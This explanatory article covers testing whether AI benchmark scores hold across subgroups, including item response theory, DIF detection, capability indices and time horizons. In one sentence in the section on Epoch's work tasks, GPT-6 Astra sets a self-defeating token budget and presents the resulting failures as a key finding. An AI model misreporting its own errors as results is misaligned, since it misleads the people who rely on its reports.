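# Testing whether an AI capability holds uniformly across subgroups of inputs

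## What a single score claims and how it can mislead

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that developers and outside evaluators use to test AI models. A grader marks each answer right or wrong, and the average of those marks is the aggregate score, which appears on leaderboards and in model announcements. MMLU, a widely used benchmark for language models, has 14,042 multiple-choice items in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy, and most people who cite an MMLU result give a single percentage.

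Hardly anyone cares about those 14,042 questions for their own sake. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, takes the case of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions correctly. People report such a score because they expect it to generalize, in two senses. The modest claim is that the model should correctly answer about 86% of further questions from the same source. The ambitious claim is that the model has a hidden property, such as reasoning ability or safety, that should also show up in differently worded items, other formats and real use. A longer test makes the 86% estimate more precise, but it doesn't support the claim about the hidden property if the items depend on something else. The chapter imagines a coding benchmark whose makers copied the items from a popular tutorial site. Its scores barely change between runs, but the top models are exactly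 those that trained on the site, so the benchmark measures memory of particular solutions.

Anyone who reads an average as a measure of ability also assumes that all the items depend on the same ability and that the benchmark's mix of items is the one that matters. People have long disputed whether a single ability underlies performance on a test. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, trace this dispute to Charles Spearman, who proposed a general factor of intelligence in 1904, and to Louis Thurstone, who divided that factor into separate primary abilities in 1938. Psychometrics, the science of testing people, developed around such disputes, and its methods apply to language models with little change.

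### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The main tool is item response theory (IRT), a set of formulas for the probability that a test-taker passes an item. The probability depends on the test-taker's ability, θ, which nobody observes directly, and on properties of the item. The data form a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each item, and a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail in each cell. Fitting a formula to the table estimates the abilities and item properties together.

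In the simplest formula an item has one property, its difficulty b. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, who fitted the standard formulas to the answers of more than a hundred language models, write it as

P(pass) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is the one-parameter model (1PL), or Rasch model. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the chance of passing depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the gap is zero, the test-taker passes half the time. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of passing. For example, a 73% chance means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.

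The two-parameter model (2PL) adds discrimination, a:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)).

An item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. Suppose one test-taker's ability is a unit below the item's difficulty and another's is a unit above. If a = 2, the first passes 12% of the time and the second 88%. If a = 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so their results on the item are much weaker evidence of which one is more able.

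Multiple-choice tests need one more term, because a test-taker who knows nothing will still be right now and then. The three-parameter model (3PL) puts a floor c under the curve:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b)).

With four answer options, c might be about 0.25. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty then passes 62.5% of the time, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. For arithmetic problems with open answers, c should be close to zero, and the formula reduces to the two-parameter one.

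The scale can look quite lopsided when it is fitted to real data. Paquin and Jain applied the two-parameter model to the MMLU answers of 1,000 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. The estimated abilities ran from −2.02 to 3.14 and the difficulties from −5.00 to 7.12. Every model therefore had less than a 50% chance of passing the hardest items.

These formulas also show what using the plain average assumes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common practice of using the mean score to represent a model's performance. Taken strictly, this practice treats the total score as a sufficient statistic, meaning that once an evaluator has the total, knowing which items the model passed does not change the estimate of ability. Suppose two answer sheets have the same total and differ on only two items.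 On one sheet the model passed item j and failed item k, and on the other it did the reverse. If the total is sufficient, the relative probability of the two sheets cannot depend on ability. That relative probability equals the odds of passing j divided by the odds of passing k, so the log-odds of the two items must differ by the same constant at every level of ability. The same holds for every other pair, so all the items share a single curve, shifted left or right by their difficulty. This is the Rasch model, which assumes that one ability underlies every item and that all items discriminate equally.

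This is a good deal more than most people who quote a percentage would knowingly sign up to. Under the two-parameter model, for instance, the total that keeps all the information about ability is a weighted one, in which each passed item counts in proportion to its discrimination. Truong and colleagues allow that real benchmarks may only come close to having a single ability. For that case they give each test-taker several abilities and each item a separate loading on each of them. With two abilities the formula becomes

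P(pass) = σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ − z),

where the λs are the loadings and z is the difficulty. An item about drug doses might load on arithmetic and on medical knowledge, while an item about drug names loads on medical knowledge alone. A test whose items depend on more than one ability in this way is multidimensional, and its average is a blend.

### Two models that both score 70%

Suppose a benchmark has 60 items that test knowledge of a technical field and 40 that test troubleshooting (working out why a procedure failed). Model A passes 42 of the knowledge items and 28 of the troubleshooting items. Model B passes 54 and 16.

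| | 60 knowledge items | 40 troubleshooting items | All 100 items | Two parts weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 90% | 40% | 70% | 65% |

The models tie on the leaderboard, but someone who needs help with troubleshooting would find A far better, and someone who wants facts looked up would prefer B. Weighting the two parts equally puts A ahead, and giving knowledge more than 60% of the weight puts B ahead. They tie only because the benchmark happens to have three knowledge items for every two troubleshooting items. More generally, *AI Cartography* (2026) includes a short proof that whenever items load on several abilities, test-takers with different abilities can have identical totals.

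Existing benchmarks have accidental weights like these. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average gives law almost six times the influence. They see no reason, before looking at any data, to expect law to be a better sign of general intelligence than chemistry. Paquin and Jain count about 78% of MMLU's items as outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), so the overall average is weighted toward non-STEM subjects.

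Weighting subgroups equally isn't neutral either, because the score then depends on how someone divided the subgroups. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses average scores to place many benchmarks on one scale, acknowledges a version of this problem. If someone arbitrarily splits a benchmark into two of similar difficulty, the method in effect counts it twice, even though no model's answers have changed.

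### Groups of test-takers, versions of an item, sets of items

To ask whether a test works equally well "across groups" can mean several things, and people often confuse them. They call for different data.

In human testing the groups are nearly always groups of test-takers, such as men and women or native and foreign speakers, who all answer the same items. Measurement invariance is a property of tests in this setting. Sühr and colleagues take their definition from the psychometrician William Meredith. With X for the scores, θ for the ability and g for the group, it reads

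F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ),

where F is the distribution of scores. Among test-takers of equal ability, in other words, group membership makes no further difference to the scores. For AI the groups may be humans and language models, as when researchers give a chatbot a personality questionnaire written for people. They may also be families of models from different developers. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic on HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. The question in all these cases is whether equal scores mean the same thing for test-takers of different kinds.

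A second kind of comparison keeps the test-takers fixed and changes the wording or language of the items. Dhar and colleagues gave the same 102 models 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each in 11 languages. An evaluator here wants to know whether changing the language makes certain items harder or lowers performance on all of them. Since each translated problem has an original, the evaluator can compare the versions item by item.

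Splitting a benchmark by subject or harm domain is different, because each set contains different items. HarmBench, for example, divides into direct harmful requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. One can ask whether the same ability drives the answers in all three sets and how well a model does in each, but not whether a given item is harder in the copyright set than in the direct set, because no item belongs to both. Paquin and Jain, who compared MMLU's STEM items with the rest, describe their test as an item-side analogue of measurement invariance and keep the term itself for groups of test-takers.

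An evaluator may show that every MMLU item works the same way for Llama and Qwen, two families of open-weight models, without learning whether the chemistry and law items measure the same ability. Evidence that they do would not show how the test works in Swahili.

### Impact, DIF and multidimensionality

Results can differ between groups or versions for more than one reason. Impact is a difference in ability itself. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference in the chance of passing a particular item that remains after matching the groups on ability. *Score‐based tests for parameter instability in ordinal factor models* calls the two fundamentally different, and a four-item test can show why.

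Suppose a language model takes the four items in its strongest language. From easiest to hardest, their difficulties are two logits below the model's ability, one logit below it, equal to it, and one logit above it. The table shows the model's chance of passing each item in that language and in a second language under three assumptions.

| | Strongest language | Second language: ability one logit lower | Second language: only item 2 harder | Second language: item 2 harder, item 3 easier |
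|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 88% | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| Item 2 | 73% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Item 3 | 50% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Item 4 | 27% | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 54% | 60% |

In the first case, ability is one logit lower in the second language. An item's pass rate of 73% falls to 50%, and the average drops by about 19 points (the table rounds it to 20). Yet a search for DIF finds nothing, because it allows for the overall difference between the languages and then looks for items that depart from it, and all four items have moved by the same logit. Finding no DIF therefore doesn't show how well the model will serve a user of the second language.

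The pass rates in this case would be identical if the model's ability were unchanged and a clumsy translator had made every item exactly one logit harder. Lyu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Multi-Group Regularized Gaussian Variational Estimation*, state the general result that making all the items harder for a group is statistically equivalent to lowering the group's average ability. The formulas contain only the difference θ − b, so the scale has no fixed zero. To separate DIF from impact, an evaluator needs anchor items, which are assumed to work the same way in both groups, and reads any difference on those items as a difference in ability. The separation depends on that assumption, but according to *Anchor Point Selection*, with real data there is no way to check whether the choice of anchors worked.

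Strictly speaking, DIF occurs when only item 2 becomes harder, perhaps because the translator chose an ambiguous word. The model's results on the other three items, which serve as anchors, show that it is as able as before. The average also falls by six points, so a reader who saw only the average would mistake this for a small loss of ability.

In the last column, item 2 has become a logit harder and item 3 a logit easier, so the shifts cancel and the average is unchanged. Something similar happens in questionnaires for people. Terluin, van der Wouden and de Vet (2019), in *Measurement equivalence of the Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire (4DSQ)*, compared adolescents with adults on a 50-item mental-health questionnaire and found DIF in nine items. Trouble getting to sleep, for example, was a sign of less severe distress in adolescents than in adults. The effect on the scale scores was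 negligible, and they concluded that clinicians could read those scores in the same way for both ages. Because DIF can leave a total almost unchanged, a stable total is not evidence that its items are free of DIF.

An item can show DIF without being flawed. Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning*, a methods guide for health researchers, separates adverse DIF, which comes from an accident of measurement such as a word that two groups understand differently, from benign DIF, which reflects a real difference in how the trait shows itself. No purely statistical method can tell them apart unambiguously, so somebody has to read the items. In an exercise on AI evaluation, Stanford AIMS Lab asks its students when DIF is a fault to repair and when it is a genuine difference that a benchmark should capture.

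Multidimensionality can also produce DIF in items that have nothing wrong with them. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) explains that items will seem to favor one group if the answers depend on a second ability that the analysis leaves out, and groups with equal scores on the main ability differ on the second. Models A and B would be an extreme example if one developer's models all resembled A and another's all resembled B. An evaluator who matched them on total score would treat them all as equally able, at 70%. The A-like models would then do better than the B-like models on the troubleshooting items, by 70% to 40%, and worse on the knowledge items, by 70% to 90%. On average, every part of the test would show DIF. Rewriting the items would not help, because the DIF comes from matching the models on one number when the test measures two abilities.

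### When one number is enough

Everyone in the debate agrees that any summary discards information, but they disagree about when one number is enough for the decision at hand. The 70% that A and B both score is a good summary for a buyer whose work is 60% looking up facts and 40% troubleshooting, but it is nearly useless to a buyer who needs only troubleshooting.

Part of the disagreement is about whether language models have one general ability or several. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesizes that one ability may be enough to describe them, even though human minds seem to need several, because all of them learned by predicting text from the internet. If that is right, models with a profile like B's will be rare, and an average will lose little information. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) treats this as a question to settle for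 each benchmark, and proposes a measure of how evenly a model's performance is spread over the subdomains.

Whether a single score is enough depends on its use. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank models on overall safety, and that a ranking is enough for some purposes, but they deny that it can show one model to be safer than another in any particular respect. Even a ranking may be good enough for one reader and too coarse for another. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, found that the order of models was stable overall but often sensitive to the choice of items when two models were within a percentage point of each other. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capability may care less about its average score than about its score on the part of the test where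 it is strongest.

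## The case for one number

The case for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, which can be true even if models have more than one ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 15 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The typical rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as closely (0.68) as benchmarks from the same field (0.79).

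If so, a table of 15 scores largely repeats one piece of information 15 times. A number that pools them is easier to report and less affected by the flaws of any one benchmark.

A single number can also help compare models over time, which is hard to do with one benchmark because each benchmark only distinguishes models within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives two examples. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Comparing models many years apart, or finding out whether progress is speeding up, therefore requires combining benchmarks.

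### Joining the benchmarks

The Rosetta Stone team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gathered 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one formula to all of them:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter formula of item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of an item and a percentage in place of a pass or fail. The slope depends on how widely the benchmark's items vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most to passing most, and the curve is steep.

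Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. If many models have scores on benchmarks 1 and 2, those scores show how much harder one is than the other. If other models link benchmark 2 to benchmark 3, a model tested only on benchmark 1 can go on the same scale as a model tested only on benchmark 3. The 1,324 scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To keep enough overlap, the team dropped every model with three or fewer scores.

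The fitting program chooses capabilities, difficulties and slopes to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. This takes a few seconds and mostly uses existing data. As with θ and b, the scale has no fixed zero. It also has no fixed unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes leaves every prediction unchanged. The team therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

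Epoch AI publishes a continually updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. It uses the same formula but sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current fit is Bayesian, so each model gets a range of plausible values as well as a score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that are equally difficult but have different slopes. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a much steeper slope.

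With one number per model, the formula explained on average 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. The scale also let the team track progress over a long period. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A straight-line extension of the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when models trained to reason at length arrived. In simulations, the team could usually detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months. But the method also raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs where the rate had not changed, so an alarm is only a reason to look closer.

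The team assumed that capability is one number, though they wrote that this is "of course not the case". They chose the assumption for its simplicity, to find out whether the crudest version would be informative.

They also conceded a weakness of using benchmark averages, which they chose because many benchmarks have no published item results. The fit counts each benchmark's score once, whether the benchmark has 100 items or 14,000, so splitting a benchmark in two doubles its weight. A field that attracts many similar benchmarks gains extra weight in much the same way, and the team thought their own collection probably leaned toward mathematics and reasoning. The method also cannot detect DIF from averages, because they hide any item that is unexpectedly easy or hard for one family of models.

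The units are also open to dispute. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals come from modeling assumptions, as they do with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. This objection affects claims that progress has doubled in speed, but not the ranking of the models.

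### What one factor explains

Principal component analysis is a more direct way to test how many dimensions the scores have. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variance. Psychologists get a similar share, typically 40% to 60%, when they give people a battery of mental tests. Every benchmark had a positive weight in Epoch AI's first component, and the weights were fairly even, as one would expect of a general factor.

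The second component was only just larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It gave positive weights to benchmarks on which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise. Most models have no score on most benchmarks, and the analysis filled each gap with values from the five most similar cases, which may make the data look tidier than they are.

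Half the variance is a lot for one number to explain, but how large a general factor looks depends on which models are in the pool. Suppose a model's score in each field is its general level plus a quirk specific to that field, and the quirks have a standard deviation of 1. In a pool that runs from very weak to very strong models, the general levels might have a standard deviation of 3, so the correlation between any two fields is 3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.90. If the pool includes only models from the last few months, whose general levels have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.20. With 12 such fields, the first component would explain 91% of the variance in the wide pool and 27% in the narrow one, even though the quirks are the same size in both.

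Epoch AI's own data have this feature. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), while another covers only models released since December 2024. Epoch AI points out that models separated by years differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks that cover a wide range of release dates. The general factor therefore partly measures release date. Defenders can fairly answer that a wide pool is right for studying progress over years, but the high correlations are much less informative than they appear for someone choosing between two models released in the same month.

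The general factor also has two possible causes, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves them all. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers raise them all together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for prediction because, in the contingent world, a developer could stop working on one ability, or push one much harder than the rest, and the single number would no longer describe its models well. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect.

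Later results support part of this. Epoch AI now also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the pattern in its title in most generations of Claude, though the mathematics index of two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, was within a point of their general index.

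Two leading models can even swap places between the general index and a field's index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general index of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. On software engineering, Fable leads 167 to 164. These differences are small on a scale where GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 20 points apart, so they barely weaken the general index as a record of progress. But the field indexes can't show whether some fields are progressing faster than others, because the method rescales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

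### Time horizons

Index points have no meaning on their own, and the most popular rival to the index avoids that problem. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then has a model attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates it with a curve of a familiar kind,

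P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The logarithm of human time plays the part of difficulty. It comes from a clock, whereas the Rosetta Stone team had to infer difficulty from the scores of other models.

The two numbers agree well. The team fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of the models with a known horizon, and checked it on the other 40%. Capability explained 85% of the variation. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75%, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The fitted line implies that the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about three times a year at the usual pace of progress. This agreement is perhaps the best single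 piece of evidence for the index, since the index predicts a measurement that another organization made in a different way. The wide range of models also contributes to the agreement.

A horizon still depends on the tasks used to measure it, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. When METR compared fields in July 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours on software, competition mathematics and science questions, but their horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Those levels are now far out of date, but they show that a single horizon can leave out large differences between kinds of work. One model could have a horizon of two hours on one kind of work and two minutes on another, even though horizons on both were growing at similar rates.

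Changing the tasks within a field can also stretch the scale. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared the horizons of seven models under versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's test. A doubling of the horizon under version 1.0 corresponded to multiplying it by about 2.3 under version 1.1 (plausible range 2.0 to 2.6). Seven models are too few to determine the size of the effect, but anyone who combines results from the two versions in one trend may mistake some of the difference in scale for faster progress.

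### Two tied models at work

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a result that seems to count against its own index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, graded by hand against the organization's standard for its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task.

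In an earlier round, graders marked each piece of work against a rubric, a list of requirements that a human employee would also have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. The 11 tasks ranged from graphics to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token budget (a limit on how much text a model may produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered graph despite seeing plenty of examples of the house style. Standard benchmarks seldom test for this kind of judgment.

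In that October round, however, the index matched the work results well. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were two points apart on the index, and both scored 65% on the work. Of the two pairs of models that nearly tied on the index, only this pair also tied on the work.

Defenders of a single number reply first that the sample is small. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. Over 11 tasks the average gap would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a gap of 17 would be a little under two standard errors. The tasks also come from one small research organization, and the rubric score is itself an average whose weights somebody chose. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and they warn that a score of 65% may reflect success on the easier requirements.

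The 17-percentage-point miss may also be smaller than it sounds. In log-odds, 65% and 82% are 0.9 apart. If success on Epoch AI's work tasks rose as steeply with the index as ARC-AGI scores do, a difference of about 4 index points would produce that gap. If it rose as gradually as WeirdML scores do, it would take about 11 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, so the miss is roughly one to two doublings. A 4-point miss is not far outside the variation in the index itself, since Lee puts Fable 5.1 at 164 and Mantell and Stewart put it at 166. An 11-point miss would be a serious error about which model to use.

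Other broad tests of work may also favor different models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. A defender of the index can cite this as support for the tie, since each model leads on one broad test of work. But this argument supports using the index only as an average over many kinds of work, not to choose a model for any one of them.

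## The case for testing items and scales before comparing scores

When one group of models outscores another, the test may be the cause. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 items require an answer format that one developer's models often get wrong. If the format lowers those models' accuracy by 20 percentage points on each of these items, their average falls by two points, though they are as good as the other models at what the benchmark is meant to measure. A two-point gap can decide first place on a leaderboard, and the averages don't show what caused it. Hirschfeld and von Brachel describe the same ambiguity in a tutorial on comparing groups of people.

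Psychometricians hold that comparing groups' scores requires first showing that the test works the same way in each group, a property called invariance. Sühr and colleagues apply this rule to AI. They call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations, and they warn against assuming it even between two language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees and on different data. Critics doubt that invariance is always necessary, or that anyone can test it with a few dozen models, but the methods for testing it are well developed.

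### Meredith's definition

The definition of invariance used so far comes from *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (Meredith, 1993). A test is invariant if, at every level of ability, the distribution of scores does not depend on group. A test is therefore not invariant if one developer's weak models score lower than other models of equal ability, even if strong models' scores don't depend on the developer.

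The definition also covers the whole distribution of scores, not just the average. Suppose two groups of equally able models both average 70%, but chance affects scores more in the first group, so its standard deviation is 10 points and the second group's is 5. If a company buys only models that score above 80%, about 16% of the first group will qualify and about 2% of the second.

The methods in this section grew out of disputes over cut-offs like this one, and over whether school and employment tests were biased against women, ethnic minorities and other groups. Raw pass rates could not settle these disputes, because groups can differ in schooling and therefore in ability. Meredith's paper defines fairness in admissions and employment testing, and argues that it requires the strictest form of invariance. One of the main tools came from medicine. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published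 it in a cancer journal in 1959, and Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer adapted it for use on test items in the 1980s at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces many American exams.

### Comparing like with like

Tests for DIF compare test-takers of equal ability because a difference in ability alone can produce a gap in overall pass rates. Suppose weak models pass an item 20% of the time, middling models 50% and strong models 80%, whichever group they belong to. Group R has 10 weak, 20 middling and 30 strong models, and group F has 30, 20 and 10. The overall pass rate is 60% for R and 40% for F. This 20-point gap is entirely impact, because models of equal ability pass at the same rate in both groups.

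The Mantel-Haenszel method makes this comparison within bands of test-takers who have similar matching scores, usually their totals on the test. In each band, the analyst divides the odds of passing the item in the reference group (R) by the odds in the focal group (F), the one that the item may disadvantage. A weighted average of these ratios gives a single figure for the item. In the next example, each group has 20 models in each band.

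| Ability band | R passes | R fails | F passes | F fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Middle | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| High | 18 | 2 | 15 | 5 | 3 |

If A and B are R's passes and fails in a band, C and D are F's, and N is the number of models in the band, the common odds ratio is

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N).

Here N is 40 in every band. The numerator is (150 + 150 + 90) / 40 = 9.75 and the denominator is (50 + 50 + 30) / 40 = 3.25, so α is 3. At equal ability, a model in group R has three times the odds of passing this item.

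ETS multiplies the natural logarithm of the ratio by −2.35, which gives about −2.6. The minus sign means that the item favors the reference group. ETS calls a size below 1 negligible, 1 to 1.5 moderate, and anything larger large, provided that the difference is also statistically significant. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates these limits into pass rates. If half of the reference group at some level of ability passes an item, about 39% of the focal group at that level passes when the item is at the lower limit, and about 35% when it is at the upper limit. In the example, 25% would pass.

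To test significance, the analyst works out how many passes R would be expected to have if group made no difference. R has half the models in each band, so it should have half the passes, which is 7.5, 12.5 and 16.5. It actually has 6.5 more in total. The Mantel-Haenszel formula converts this excess into a statistic of 5.7, above the usual threshold of 3.84. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 1.7% of the time.

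That looks convincing for one item, but a benchmark has many. An analyst who tests 100 sound items at the 5% level should expect five false alarms, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of items, so each item must reach 0.05%. The item in the example is then no longer significant, even though 120 models took the test and the odds ratio is well into the large range. It would barely reach significance with twice as many models and the same pass rates.

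Stewart and colleagues used another correction when they applied the Mantel-Haenszel method to HarmBench, with models grouped into three ability bands. They repeatedly simulated data without DIF, recorded the largest item statistic in each simulation, and used the 95th percentile of those maxima as their cut-off. If no item had DIF, there would be only about a 5% chance of any item exceeding it.

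In very large samples, by contrast, even negligible differences can be statistically significant. Cichrová and colleagues looked for DIF between 11- and 15-year-olds in a survey of eight health complaints with 180,553 respondents. Six complaints showed a significant difference, but for some of them, such as feeling low, the difference was negligible by every measure. The difference was larger for trouble sleeping. Among adolescents with the same average overall score, 83% of the 15-year-olds reported it, compared with 70% of the 11-year-olds. Because significance doesn't measure the size of a difference, analysts normally require a difference to be both significant and large enough to matter before they flag an item.

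### When the gap depends on ability

The Mantel-Haenszel method works best if the odds ratio is about the same at every level of ability, which psychometricians call uniform DIF. It can miss DIF entirely if one group has the advantage at low ability and the other has it at high ability. Suppose group R passes an item 20%, 50% and 80% of the time in the low, middle and high ability bands, and group F passes it 40%, 50% and 60% of the time. With 20 models from each group in each band, the common odds ratio is exactly 1, because R's disadvantage among weak models cancels its advantage among strong ones. Yet the item separates weak from strong models much more sharply in R than in F, which is an example of non-uniform DIF.

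Logistic regression can detect both. It models the odds of passing as

ln(odds) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃(θ × G),

where θ is the matching score and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The analyst fits the equation three times: with ability alone, then with the group term, then with the product of ability and group as well. If adding the group term improves the fit by more than chance would, the item has uniform DIF. If the product term improves it further, the group gap changes with ability and the DIF is non-uniform.

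Analysts often measure the size of the effect by the gain in R², which indicates how well the equation fits. A common rule from 2001 treats a gain below 0.035 as negligible and one above 0.07 as large. Cichrová and colleagues simulated tests under 1,008 combinations of sample size, test length and other conditions, and found these limits far too demanding. Only 27% of the items with uniform DIF and 9% of those with non-uniform DIF fell into the right size class. Limits of 0.01 and 0.021 for uniform DIF, and of 0.002 and 0.008 for non-uniform DIF, raised these figures to 63% and 42%, so the size class of a single item is still often wrong.

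Both methods usually match test-takers on an observed score, which only approximates ability. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation*, point out that the total score is a safe substitute under the Rasch model, where it contains all the information about ability. If items differ in discrimination, matching on the total score no longer matches test-takers exactly on ability, so a sound item can appear to favor one group when the groups differ in average ability.

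IRT-based tests avoid this by estimating the abilities and the item curves together. The analyst fits a model in which an item has the same difficulty and discrimination in both groups, then a second in which these may differ, and checks whether the second fits significantly better. A difference in difficulty shifts the curve sideways (uniform DIF), and a difference in discrimination changes its slope (non-uniform DIF). The area between the two groups' curves measures the size of the effect, and it equals the difference in difficulty when the slopes are equal. For an item with a discrimination of 1, Cichrová and colleagues set the threshold for large DIF at 0.638 logits to match the ETS scale.

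These tests depend on the curves having the right shape. Wallin and Huang describe an analysis of TIMSS, an international school test, in which some of the DIF between countries disappeared once the analysts allowed asymmetric curves.

### Which items can serve as anchors

All these methods assume that test-takers can be matched on ability. If the matching score includes items with DIF, test-takers with equal scores may not be equally able. Matching on the rest score, which leaves out the item under study, removes only that item's influence.

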